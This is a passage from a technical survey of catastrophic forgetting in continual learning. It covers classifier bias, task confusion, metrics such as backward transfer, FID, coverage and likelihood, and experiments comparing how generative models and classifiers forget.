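Training only on new data also pushes a classifier to stop predicting the old classes, as the theory above implies. Storing some old examples does not fully remove this bias. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, note that examples of new classes still outnumber the few stored examples of old ones, and that the last layer's weights and biases tend to be larger for the new classes.

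The two normal classes show how much this can reduce accuracy even when no features are lost. At horizontal position x, the log-odds of the right class over the left are 4x, so the boundary is at 0. Suppose the classifier learns the left class first, and training on the right class then adds 12 to the log-odds everywhere. The boundary moves to −3, where 4x + 12 = 0. Only left-class points more than one standard deviation to the left of their centre are still classified correctly, so accuracy on that class falls from 97.7 to about 16 percent. Accuracy on the right class rises to almost 100 percent. The classifier still orders the points from left to right as before, and subtracting 12 from the log-odds would restore its original accuracy.

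Bias in a classifier and mass forgetting in a generator can be the same error measured in two ways. Adding 12 to the log-odds is equivalent to reducing the old class's share of the output from one half to about 6 in a million, a class-mass error of 5.3 nats. A generative classifier can avoid this error by setting the class frequencies directly.

Correcting the bias helps much less in real networks than in this example. In the 2021 experiments by van de Ven and colleagues, the best bias-correction method reached 48.8 percent on the digits and 24.4 percent on CIFAR-10, still far below joint training. One of these methods, the "labels trick", prevents the imbalance by comparing only the current task's classes during training. It scored 32.5 percent on the digits, even though it never trained the network to distinguish between digits from different tasks.

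That result also counts against a ceiling proposed by Khademi Nori and Kim, who hypothesise that methods which only reduce forgetting cannot exceed 100/T percent accuracy with T tasks, or 20 percent with five. Naive fine-tuning often ends close to that figure, but so would a network that recognised only the latest classes, as with the digits. Khademi Nori and Kim acknowledge that some results in other work are above the ceiling. The 42.1 percent that naive fine-tuning reached on CLINC is well above the 10 percent ceiling for ten tasks.

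### What was forgotten and what was never learned

A decomposition that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, and that Momeni and Liu set out, separates the two. For a class y in task t,

P(y|x) = P(y|x, t) P(t|x).

The first factor is the ability to choose among the classes within a task, and a decline in this ability is forgetting. The second is the ability to identify an input's task, which depends on comparisons the network may never have learned.

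In the digit experiment described earlier, giving the naively trained network the pair each digit came from raised its accuracy by about 64 points. Its accuracy was still about 14 points below what joint training achieved on the ten-way test, and this gap is a rough estimate of the forgetting. The labels trick recovered about 13 points on the same pairs, which suggests that bias explains some of the 64 points but missing comparisons explain more.

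In the five-task CIFAR-10 result, by contrast, accuracy on earlier tasks was close to guessing even when the test specified which task each image came from, so task confusion was hardly needed to explain the failure. Khademi Nori and Kim found that confusion reduced accuracy more than forgetting did in their own CIFAR-10 experiment, so which effect is larger depends on the network and its training as well as on the data.

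In one experiment with stored examples, most of the apparent forgetting came from the growing number of possible answers. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and kept 20 examples per class. The usual forgetting score, the average drop from each task's best accuracy, was 28.8 points. They then measured accuracy on all the classes learned up to a given task, excluding later classes from the possible answers. On this measure, the average drop was only 0.4 points.

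Missing comparisons accounted for less than half of the remaining gap to training with all the data. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained one network's features to separate classes across tasks and another's to separate them only within tasks, then fitted both output layers on stored examples of every class. The networks reached 40.6 and 34.8 percent accuracy with 20 examples per class, and 66.8 and 56.6 percent with all the old data. The second network therefore still gained about 22 points from the extra data, which the researchers attribute mainly to better features within each task.

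The usual forgetting score measures how far accuracy falls from its level just after a task is learned, so it counts never having learned to tell two classes apart as forgetting. After the first CIFAR-10 task, a network can label airplanes correctly on the ten-way test because training has never rewarded it for answering "ship" or "bird". Its high initial accuracy does not show that it can tell an airplane from a ship. When ships arrive and the network begins to confuse the two, its accuracy on airplanes falls, and the score treats that drop as forgetting even though the network had never learned the difference.

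## How forgetting is scored in each setting and what the scores miss

Nearly every forgetting score for classifiers summarises the same table of accuracies. After each of T tasks, researchers test the network on every task it has trained on so far and record R_ij, its accuracy on task j after training on task i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, derive average accuracy and backward transfer from this matrix. With three tasks and invented percentages, it might look like this:

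| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After task 1** | 80 | | |
| **After task 2** | 84 | 90 | |
| **After task 3** | 50 | 60 | 94 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, here 68 percent. Backward transfer is the average change on the earlier tasks between the moment the network finished learning each one and the end of the sequence:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} (R_Tj − R_jj).

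In the example it is −30 points, because both earlier tasks lost 30. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the earlier tasks. The forgetting measure, which Guo and colleagues list alongside backward transfer, usually starts from each task's best earlier accuracy instead:

F = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} (max_{i<T} R_ij − R_Tj).

Accuracy on task 1 rose to 84 percent after task 2, so the drops are 34 and 30 points, and the forgetting measure is their average, 32 points.

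Papers also sometimes use the same name for different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious software, averages backward transfer over every later stage, not only the last. In the example, this gives (4 − 30 − 30)/3, or −18.7 points. Comparing forgetting figures from two papers therefore requires checking how each one defines the measure.

None of these differences measures how well the network learned the tasks initially. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) adds the average learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal, which is 88 percent here. A network that reached 55 percent on every two-way task and stayed there would have a forgetting measure of zero and an average learning accuracy of 55 percent.

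Testing only at the end of each task also misses temporary forgetting during training. De Lange and colleagues tested networks after every training step and found that performance on earlier tasks drops sharply but temporarily just after a new task begins, which they call the stability gap. An average score can also stay level while a model loses some correct answers and gains others, so it helps to count the lost answers individually.

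### How wrong a wrong answer is

Accuracy does not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four classes and a test image from the first class. Model A gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01. Model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both models choose a wrong label, so accuracy scores them alike, although the correct class is only 0.01 below the top choice for A and 0.65 below it for B.

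Anwar and colleagues propose six scores that use the full list of probabilities. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The confusion margin is one plus the probability of the true label minus the highest probability, averaged over test pictures. It is 0.99 for A and 0.35 for B. The true-label rank score is

1 − (rank − 1)/(C − 1),

where C is the number of classes and the rank is the true label's place when the classes are sorted by probability. The true label is second for A and last for B, so their scores are 0.67 and 0. A logarithmic version, which is gentler on distant errors, gives 0.50 and 0.

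The experiments used CIFAR-100, split into five tasks of 20 classes, with a memory of 2,000 examples. In 31 observations, accuracy on a class had fallen to 0 percent. The middle half of the confusion margins in these cases ranged from 0.32 to 0.50, and the highest was 0.85. The median rank score was 0.65, or an average place of about 36th out of 100.

Anwar and colleagues interpret the spread as a difference in how much the network retains about each class. The margins support this only weakly. In the same observations, the average probability of the true label was between 0 and 0.01 for the middle half of cases, so most of the variation in the margin must come from the other term, the highest probability, which measures the network's confidence in its wrong answers. A network that divides its probability among several new classes gets a better margin than one that puts most of it on a single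 new class, even if both have lost the old class. The ranks are better evidence that something remains, though an old class might also rank above classes the network has not been trained on yet, which requires no memory of the old class.

A second experiment tested whether the extra information is useful by replaying more examples from the classes whose scores were falling fastest over the last three passes through the data. Choosing classes by logarithmic rank gave a final accuracy of 41.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent when choosing by accuracy. Choosing by the ordinary training loss also gave 41.1 percent. The probabilities therefore contain useful information that accuracy misses, but the standard loss already captures it.

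Rank and margin both equal 1 for any correct answer, so neither changes when the probability of "airplane" falls from 0.99 to 0.60. Two of the other scores, the mean probability of the true label and a rescaled KL divergence, do change. They bring the scoring of classifiers closer to the stricter standard for generators, but both are nearly at their minimum once accuracy reaches zero.

### One distance for a whole distribution

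A generator produces no answers to mark, so most image studies measure the distance between a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones. The usual choice is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It takes its features from Inception-v3, an image classifier with fixed weights, and fits a normal distribution to each set of features. The score is

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^{1/2}),

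where μ_r and μ_g are the means of the real and generated features, Σ_r and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

FID depends only on means and covariances. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) gives an example of two plainly different pentagons of points in the plane that have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero.

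A single distance also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. In one dimension, the two classes from the theory sections are centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 1 and half the data. Together they have mean 0, variance 5 and standard deviation 2.24. If a generator samples each class perfectly but draws 10 percent of its samples from the left class and 90 percent from the right, its output has mean 1.6 and standard deviation 1.56. The squared Fréchet distance between the output and the data is 1.6² + (2.24 − 1.56)², or about 3.0.

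A second generator has the right shares, but each class has a standard deviation of about 3.4. Its overall mean is 0 and its overall standard deviation is 3.97, so the squared distance is (3.97 − 2.24)², again about 3.0. About a fifth of its samples lie beyond −5 or 5, where only about 0.1 percent of the data do. The first generator needs its class shares corrected and the second needs better samples, but the distance is the same. Three more generators make the point sharper:

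| Generator | Squared Fréchet distance | Class-mass error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect samples, shares of 10 and 90 percent | 3.0 | 0.51 |
| Equal shares, standard deviation of 3.4 in each class | 3.0 | 0 |
| Right class only | 5.5 | infinite |
| Equal shares, the same sample every time in each class | 0.06 | 0 |
| One normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 5 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth generator has completely mode-collapsed, but its distance is a fiftieth of the first one's. The last generator doesn't separate the classes and puts about three times as much probability density as the data at the midpoint between them, yet it gets a perfect score. Collapse would normally raise FID more than this, because Inception-v3 supplies 2,048 features and collapse removes variation from many of them. But FID would still combine that loss with all the others in a single number.

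### From a distance to a forgetting score

Image-generation studies build the same kind of matrix as classifier studies, with a quality score m_ij in place of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues define three summaries. Average final quality is the mean of the last row. Average incremental quality is the mean of every row's own average, so it describes the whole sequence. The forgetting rate, for a score such as FID where lower is better, is

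FR = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{j<T} (m_Tj − m_jj).

Suppose the FIDs are 10 after the first task, 30 and 12 after the second, and 70, 50 and 14 after the third. Average final quality is then 44.7, average incremental quality is 25.2, and the forgetting rate is 49. The incremental average looks much better because it includes the early stages, when the model had little to forget.

The definitions differ here too. *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models* (Zając, Deja and colleagues, 2023) and *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) include the last task in the average, although the model has had no chance to forget it. Their formula would give 32.7 for the same run. With five tasks, it always gives a figure 20 percent lower than the formula of Zhang and colleagues.

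*FoCL* (Lao, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a forgetfulness score that averages the rise in distance over all later stages, like the backward transfer in *FreeMOCA*. The score would be 39.3 here. The *FoCL* method trains a generator on one class at a time and protects earlier classes by matching the features of the generator's pictures to those of pictures from an earlier copy. The paper compares this with matching the pictures pixel by pixel, using FID as the distance in the score.

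On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the generator that matched features had a forgetfulness score of 66.2 and the one that matched pixels had 13.1, where a higher score means more forgetting. Yet a classifier trained on real digits recognised the two generators' digits about equally often, 77.3 and 76.7 percent of the time. Lao and colleagues suggest that matching features preserves what identifies a digit but not the fine detail, which FID also measures.

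### Little to forget

Any forgetting score based on the difference between earlier and later results favors models that learned badly in the first place. Zając and colleagues trained a diffusion model in five tasks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. With a penalty on any change to the parameters, the model had an FID forgetting score of −1.8, as if it had slightly improved on its old tasks, compared with 94.6 for naive fine-tuning.

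The final averages were much closer, with FIDs of 95.5 and 107.5. Subtracting the forgetting score from the final average gives the average FID just after the model learned each task, which was 13 with naive fine-tuning and 97 with the penalty. The penalised model forgot nothing because it had learned almost nothing new. Zhang and colleagues found that another parameter penalty also gave nearly zero forgetting but poor final quality on several benchmarks.

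Lao and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes the model learned each task well. For comparisons where that is doubtful, they add the distance on the current task to the average rise on the earlier ones. A generator stuck at an FID of 97 on every task would have an original score of 0 and a compensated score of 97. The adjustment keeps such a generator from appearing successful, but it combines learning and forgetting in one number. Reporting the diagonal of the matrix alongside the forgetting rate keeps them separate.

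### Class shares

Class-mass error uses a fixed classifier's labels for the generated pictures to detect wrong class shares and the loss of whole classes. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2023) reports it alongside FID to check whether the model still produces all the classes it has learned. The error does not reflect collapse within a class, and it reflects poor quality only when the classifier starts to mislabel the pictures.

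Labelling the samples with a classifier adds error. A classifier with its boundary at 0 would put 11.8 percent of the 10/90 generator's samples in the left class, instead of 10 percent, because some samples from the right class fall left of 0. The measured class-mass error would then be 0.44 nats instead of 0.51.

A few mislabeled pictures can change the error far more when classes have nearly vanished. Suppose eight of ten classes are missing from 10,000 generated pictures. If the classifier mistakenly assigns one picture to each missing class, the error is 5.2 nats, but if it assigns ten to each, the error is 3.4 nats. The same generator could receive either score. Zhang and colleagues avoid a related score, the accuracy of a pretrained classifier on conditional samples, because such classifiers are not always available and often mislabel generated pictures that differ from their training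 data.

### Precision, recall and coverage

For generators, precision measures how realistic the samples are, and recall measures how much of the real data's range they cover. Both use a ball around each picture's features, whose radius is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the same set (real or generated). Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside the ball of at least one real picture. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside the ball of at least one generated picture. Low precision points to a loss of quality, and low recall to mode dropping or mode collapse.

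Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found that these scores can fail to show that two identical distributions match, and that outliers distort them. A generated picture far from all the others has a huge ball that may contain many real pictures. They proposed coverage instead, which is the share of real pictures whose ball contains at least one generated picture. Coverage suits a before-and-after comparison particularly well because its balls depend only on the real data, so they stay the same when the generator changes.

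Both approaches test only whether a picture is inside a ball. Vashist and colleagues added increasing noise to compressed versions of 5,000 photographs and then restored them to full size. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 throughout, although the damage was visible. The test was easy to pass because the comparison set included each damaged picture's own original. Their alternative, Chamfer distance, averages the distance from each generated picture to the nearest real one and, separately, from each real picture to the nearest generated one. It rose steadily with the noise.

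Recall can also overstate forgetting. When Vashist and colleagues compared two sets of real ImageNet pictures with k set to 1, precision and recall were only about 0.5. A perfect generator would score no better in that setting, so a recall of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model has lost half the distribution.

Coverage may stay high long after a class has become rare, because a few generated pictures can fall inside the balls around many real ones. *CADMA* (2026) addresses this by pairing real pictures with generated ones inside their balls, using each picture at most once and making as many pairs as possible. Its capacity-aware coverage is the number of pairs divided by the number of real pictures.

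With 100 real and 100 generated samples from the 10/90 example, and balls wide enough to contain one whole class but not the other, ordinary coverage would be 1.00. Capacity-aware coverage would be 0.60, because only 10 pairs can be formed in the left class and 50 in the right. In this simple case, one minus capacity-aware coverage equals the total variation distance between the two sets of class shares, 0.40, which bounds a plug-in classifier's excess error.

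*CADMA* tests the measure on real CIFAR-10 pictures by gradually moving samples from nine classes into the tenth, which should lower the score in a straight line from 1 to 0.1. The average error was 0.25 for recall, 0.24 for coverage, 0.05 for an earlier correction called clipped coverage, and 0.04 for the new measure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to recall, which by definition measures how much of the data the generator can produce at all, so a class that has become rare but not vanished should still count in full. Still, the test shows that recall and coverage are poor measures of gradual mass forgetting.

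The method also reports two diagnostic scores, mode dropping and mode collapse, but their definitions are unusual. In the 10/90 example, both scores would be 0.40, even though the generator still produces both classes in full variety and only their proportions are wrong. Mode dropping more commonly means that a class disappears altogether, but when that happens here, the class's real pictures no longer count toward the mode dropping score and only lower the capacity-aware coverage.

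None of these measures is safe to use alone. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested the existing measures of quality and diversity with simple checks that had precise pass criteria, and every measure failed many of them. *CADMA* appeared later, and its results also depend on the feature network, the value of k and whether the sets are the same size.

### Likelihood on held-out data

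Some generators assign a probability, or a bound on one, to any picture, so researchers can test them on real pictures kept out of training. The average negative log-likelihood equals the forward KL divergence from the data plus a constant independent of the model, so it is the score closest to the measure used in the theory. Studies usually report it in bits per dimension, which is the total divided by the number of colour or grey values in a picture.

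Zając and colleagues found that bits per dimension can be badly misleading about forgetting. After naive fine-tuning on MNIST's handwritten digits, their diffusion model produced only images resembling the last task's digits. Average FID rose by 55.6, but bits per dimension rose by only 0.10. Replaying stored examples with full weight kept the old digits recognisable. FID then rose by only 10.6 but bits per dimension rose by 0.72, so the two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders.

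The change looks small partly because of the unit, since 0.10 bits per dimension adds up to 78 bits for a digit of 784 pixels. The reversed order has a different cause. A diffusion model's likelihood combines terms for many noise levels, and the terms for nearly clean pictures dominate. After fine-tuning, the model could still remove slight noise from an old digit, which requires little knowledge of digits. It did much worse at high noise levels, where the content of a new picture is determined, but those terms contribute little to the total. Replay had the opposite effect, because the model overfitted its 200 stored examples per task mainly at low noise levels.

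This qualifies the theoretical argument about KL divergence. A change can greatly affect what a generator produces but barely affect its likelihood, or the reverse. A study that measured only likelihood could conclude that diffusion models hardly forget.

### Prompts and usefulness for training

Text-to-image models can also fail by ignoring part of the prompt. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, can measure this. For prompts that place a particular object in a new scene, such as a user's dog in a jungle, Zhang and colleagues average the generated picture's similarity to photographs of the object and its similarity to the prompt.

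The average can hide the fact that a model ignored the prompt. A model that reproduces one of its training photographs of the dog would score well on similarity to the photographs and badly on similarity to the prompt. Neither similarity detects mode collapse, since a hundred copies of one good picture have the same average as a single copy. The scores can also fall in a narrow range. With one model, naive fine-tuning scored 78.5 and joint training 80.1, while the researchers judged the sample pictures "far from perfect". *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (2026) applies the usual forgetting calculation to such scores, taking the difference between each concept's fidelity just after training and its fidelity at the end.

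Another approach tests whether generated pictures can replace real ones as training data. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, calls this fitting capacity. A new classifier trains on labelled samples from the generator, and its accuracy on real pictures is the score. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) also trains classifiers on synthetic data to measure how well the synthetic classes represent the real ones. The score falls if a class disappears, if the labels no longer match the pictures or if the samples lack variety. It may miss a loss of fine detail that leaves the classes easy to separate. It also misses errors in how often the generator produces each class if the researchers request the same number of samples from every class.

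Lao and colleagues used the reverse procedure for their digits, training the classifier on real data and testing it on generated pictures. This is weaker evidence of retention because a generator that always draws the same perfect 3 will pass, even though a classifier trained on that single 3 will fail on most real ones.

These scores can diverge widely, as Masip and colleagues' results show. Their best CIFAR-10 generator had a class-mass error of 0.15 nats, close to the 0.12 of joint training. But a classifier that used the generator's samples for replay reached only 31 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for joint training. The classifier also learned the tasks in sequence, so its own forgetting may explain some of the gap. Masip and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the complexity of the data and the small number of denoising steps used to generate each image.

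### Choices that move the score

FID depends on the number of images as well as on the generator. Vashist and colleagues treated real ImageNet images as generated samples and computed their FID against the full training set of 1.2 million. The score was 4.13 with 10,000 images, 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000, so the error is almost inversely proportional to the sample size.

Small samples are common when researchers score each task separately. A car photograph benchmark in Zhang and colleagues' collection has about 600 training pictures per task. If the number of pictures stays the same across the sequence, some of the error from small samples cancels in the forgetting rate, but it remains in the final quality score. Chamfer distance also depends on the sample. Its coverage part improved from 10.57 to 9.56 in the same ImageNet test, although the pictures came from the same source.

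Scores also depend on the feature network. Vashist and colleagues note that Inception features agree poorly with human judgements of quality, and some newer studies, including *CADMA*, use features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. The two networks produce scores on different scales, so an FID computed with Inception is not comparable to a Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2. Scores from different test protocols are not comparable either. Zhang and colleagues compare generated pictures with the training data, while Wang and colleagues use held-out test pictures. Their averages for jointly trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 are 30.2 and 23.3, a difference unrelated to forgetting.

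Whether to score the tasks together or separately depends on the failure being measured. If the 10/90 generator's two classes are scored separately, both distances are zero, and only the pooled score of 3.0 shows that the shares are wrong. If a class-conditional generator instead swaps its labels, producing the right-hand class when asked for the left-hand one and vice versa, the pooled distance is zero, but the squared distance for each class is 4², or 16. Scoring by task would also miss the swap if both classes belonged to the same task. The conditional FID in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* would detect it because it compares each class with its real counterpart.

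An unconditional generator does not label its images, so a separate classifier has to label them before they can be scored by class. Masip et al. and Palma et al. therefore combine a pooled FID with class-mass error for such models.

### What to report

A useful report gives results just after each task and at the end of training, with naive fine-tuning and joint training for comparison. Its scores should also measure the failures possible in each setting.

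| Setting | Scores to report | Failures they help separate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Accuracy matrix, with and without the task supplied; loss or true-label probability | Forgetting, task confusion, poor initial learning, loss of confidence |
| Unconditional generator | Pooled FID; class-mass error; precision and capacity-aware coverage | Loss of quality, wrong shares, mode dropping, mode collapse |
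| Class-conditional generator | FID for each class; precision and coverage; accuracy of a classifier trained on its samples | Wrong class for a label, loss of quality, mode collapse |
| Text-to-image model | Similarity to the prompt and to the object, separately; coverage or another measure of variety | Ignored prompts, wrong object, mode collapse |
| Any generator | Number of pictures, feature network, denoising steps, reference data | Differences caused by the test itself |

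Even when results are reported completely, accuracy and FID measure forgetting on different scales. A drop of one accuracy point means one more wrong answer in every hundred, and accuracy cannot fall below zero. FID is a squared distance in the feature space of a particular network. It has no fixed maximum, and a rise of one doesn't correspond to a fixed number of bad pictures.

The one-dimensional example shows that there is no general rule for converting Fréchet distance into lost classification accuracy. Two of its generators both have a squared Fréchet distance of 3.0. The plug-in classifier derived from the generator with 10/90 shares loses 1.7 points of balanced accuracy. The classifier derived from the generator with inflated classes loses none, because its boundary is still at 0.

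The share of the gap between naive fine-tuning and joint training that a method closes has no units, but it still depends on the metric's scale. Suppose the FIDs are 100 for naive fine-tuning, 25 for the method and 4 for joint training. The method has closed 78 percent of the gap. But FID is a squared distance, and using the distance itself would be just as reasonable. The distances are 10, 5 and 2, so on that scale the same method has closed 62.5 percent. A method that closed 70 percent of a classifier's accuracy gap would look worse than the generator's method on the first scale and better on the second.

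## Experiments that compare the two kinds of learning directly

Because accuracy and FID have no common scale, the best evidence comes from experiments that train generative models and classifiers on the same sequence of tasks. Few studies have done this, and most found less forgetting in the generative models, contrary to the claim that they forget more. But these studies use "generative" for very different tasks, from reconstructing an image the network has just seen to producing a new one from a prompt. Few of them check whether the outputs still follow the distribution of the earlier data.

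### Reconstructing 3D shapes

Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Positive Knowledge Transfer in Continual 3D Object Shape Reconstruction*, trained networks to predict an object's 3D shape from an image, a depth map or a sparse set of points on its surface. Most of the networks predicted signed distance, the distance from a point in space to the object's nearest surface, which is negative inside the object. The objects came from the 55 categories of ShapeNet, a collection of computer models of things such as chairs and bowls. The researchers trained the networks on five categories at a time, without returning to earlier groups or using any method to reduce forgetting.

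The score combined the share of the predicted surface that lay very close to the true one with the share of the true surface that lay very close to the predicted one. The average score over the categories learned so far held steady or rose slightly when the input was an image or a depth map. It rose further when the input was surface points, and matched the score from joint training. Each category's score stayed low until the network trained on that category, then rose sharply and remained high, so the categories were different enough that learning one did not amount to learning them all.

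Thai and colleagues contrast this with a classifier that reached only 7.92 percent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet after naive fine-tuning on ten tasks of 20 classes, compared with 60 percent for joint training. The two results come from different data and different kinds of test. The classifier had to choose among all 200 classes, so a network that recognised only the last 20 could score at most 10 percent. Its low accuracy therefore reflects task confusion as well as forgetting. Task confusion has no counterpart in reconstruction, because a network can reconstruct a chair without having to distinguish it from a bowl.

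Another of their experiments uses the same objects for both kinds of learning. The researchers trained a reconstruction network on 13 categories, one at a time, and then used its features to classify images. They assigned each image to the category with the nearest average features, computed from 20 labelled images per category. This was more accurate than an ordinary classifier that trained on the same sequence and replayed the same stored images. The reconstruction network had an advantage, because it learned from 3D shapes that the classifier never saw. The classifier's features may also have been better than its accuracy suggests. In a separate analysis of classifiers that replay stored examples, Thai and colleagues froze the features after each task and trained a new output layer on all the data, which raised accuracy nearly to the level of joint training.

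Their explanation for the missing forgetting is that successive tasks call for similar outputs. At each of 1,000 points in space, they compared the signed distances found in one category with those found in another, using the Wasserstein distance, and averaged the results. If the outputs are similar, parameters that suit one task are more likely to suit the next. In class-incremental classification the shift is about as large as it can be, because a label that is always right in one task is never right in the next. They tested the idea on four reconstruction tasks, again with 13 categories learned one at a time:

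| Task | Output shift between categories | Backward transfer (scores run from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 0.075 | −0.003 |
| 3D shape, as the camera sees it | 0.076 | −0.123 |
| Depth | 0.084 | −0.136 |
| 3D shape, in a standard pose | 0.105 | −0.220 |

The order fits the explanation, but there are only four tasks, and the first two differ by 0.001 in output shift and by 0.12 in backward transfer. The last row also limits the main result, because a drop of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 is substantial forgetting. Reconstruction therefore resists forgetting much better when categories arrive five at a time than one at a time.

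The explanation gives a reason not to extend the result to models that generate samples. A reconstruction network receives the object as its input, so one rule can serve every category. The simplest such rule is to copy the input. When Thai and colleagues trained a network to reproduce CIFAR-100 photographs one class at a time, its score rose until it matched the score of a network trained on all the classes together. An unconditional generator, by contrast, receives only noise. Training on airplanes teaches it to turn a particular noise vector into an airplane, and training on trucks then pushes the output for that same vector toward a truck. Under the output-shift account, such a generator should forget a great deal.

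### Frozen probes on a classifier and two autoencoders

Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski (2021), in *On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the difference in what the networks learn internally. They built a classifier, an autoencoder (which squeezes a picture through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it) and a variational autoencoder, all with the same hidden layers. They trained all three by naive fine-tuning on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two classes. The classifier had a separate pair of outputs for each task.

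Reconstruction error and accuracy are not comparable, so the researchers tested the network's features instead. While the network trained on a task, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of its last hidden layer to separate the task's two classes. They then froze the probe and kept testing it on those classes as the network learned later tasks. Because the probe stayed fixed, any fall in its accuracy had to come from changes in the features.

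The accuracy of the probes on the classifier dropped sharply as soon as a new task began, losing most of its value, and then drifted toward chance. On the digits and the clothing, the probes on both autoencoders stayed accurate throughout, averaging above 90 percent. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary autoencoder forgot considerably, though more gradually than the classifier, and the variational autoencoder forgot the least.

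A probe can fail even if the features still contain everything it needs, for instance because later training has moved the information to different units. Masarczyk and colleagues therefore added a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X hold a network's features for a set of pictures just after a task, and those of Y hold the features for the same pictures later, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

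where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and each feature has an average of zero. CKA is 1 if the pictures keep the same arrangement relative to one another, even if later training has rotated or shuffled the features.

The autoencoders' features also changed less than the classifiers' overall when measured by CKA, but CKA and probe accuracy sometimes gave different results. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary autoencoder's features changed very little by CKA, although its probes lost considerable accuracy. On the digits and clothing, the variational autoencoder's features changed a lot during the early tasks, yet its probes remained accurate. The finding that autoencoders forget less than classifiers is sound for these small networks, but the amount of forgetting depends on the measure.

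A separate experiment, which is easily confused with this one, does not measure forgetting at all. The networks trained only on the first pair of classes, and the researchers then trained new probes for all five pairs. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Network, trained on the first task only | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 76.8% | 74.3% | 69.2% |
| Autoencoder | 96.8% | 92.1% | 80.5% |
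| Variational autoencoder | 88.9% | 94.2% | 78.9% |

These figures show how useful the first task's features are for classes the network has never seen, so they don't measure forgetting. They may help explain the forgetting result, since features that already suit the later tasks need less change.

The position of the probe also favours the autoencoders. Their last hidden layer comes just before the output pixels and must hold enough detail to reconstruct the whole image, and a linear classifier can tell many digits apart using only the pixels. The classifier's last hidden layer only has to separate the two classes of the current task.

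Masarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders "are not strictly generative models". A variational autoencoder can generate pictures by decoding random codes, but they did not test pictures generated this way. After training on the last pair of digits, such a network might still encode and redraw a 0 while almost every random code decodes to an 8 or a 9. The diffusion model that Zając and colleagues trained on the same digits failed in a similar way.

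### Learning features without labels

Comparisons of supervised and self-supervised learning raise a similar question about features. Self-supervised methods take their training signal from the pictures instead of labels. Many train a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph, without generating anything. Masked modelling, in which the network fills in hidden parts of a picture, is closer to generation.

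Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Lifelong Representations* and report that self-supervised features repeatedly seem more robust to forgetting than supervised ones. They give two reasons. First, a classifier tends to discard whatever does not help separate its current classes, so pictures of one class end up with nearly identical features, while self-supervised training preserves more of the variation. Second, self-supervised training tends to settle in flatter regions of the loss, where a given change in the parameters does less damage. However, self-supervised training still falls short of joint training, and several studies have found that the gap widens as the number of tasks grows.

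Part of the advantage comes from the architecture. Self-supervised methods usually place a small extra network, called a projector, between the features and the loss, and discard it after training. Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, gave supervised networks a projector too. They tested the features after naive fine-tuning by labelling each picture according to its nearest neighbours:

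| Training method | CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 100 ImageNet classes, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59.8% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
| Supervised, with projector | 65.9% | 61.9% | 62.4% |
| Self-supervised (Barlow Twins) | 76.2% | 54.1% | 57.0% |

Supervised learning with the projector overtook self-supervised learning on two of these three benchmarks. It also forgot the least of the three methods in experiments with two tasks. The layer just before a classifier's output, where Masarczyk and colleagues placed their probes, is therefore a poor place to look for what a classifier retains.

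Marczak and colleagues compared networks that trained on task A and then task B with networks that trained on B alone, and tested both on A. The self-supervised network did slightly worse on A if it had trained on A first. Its features seem to survive later training because they are general, so its low forgetting is not evidence that it remembers the particular distribution of task A.

The advantage also depends on the setting. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) describes training networks from scratch on four successive chunks of data, with the same number of training steps per chunk and without introducing new classes in sequence. Sequential training markedly reduced feature quality in both supervised and self-supervised networks.

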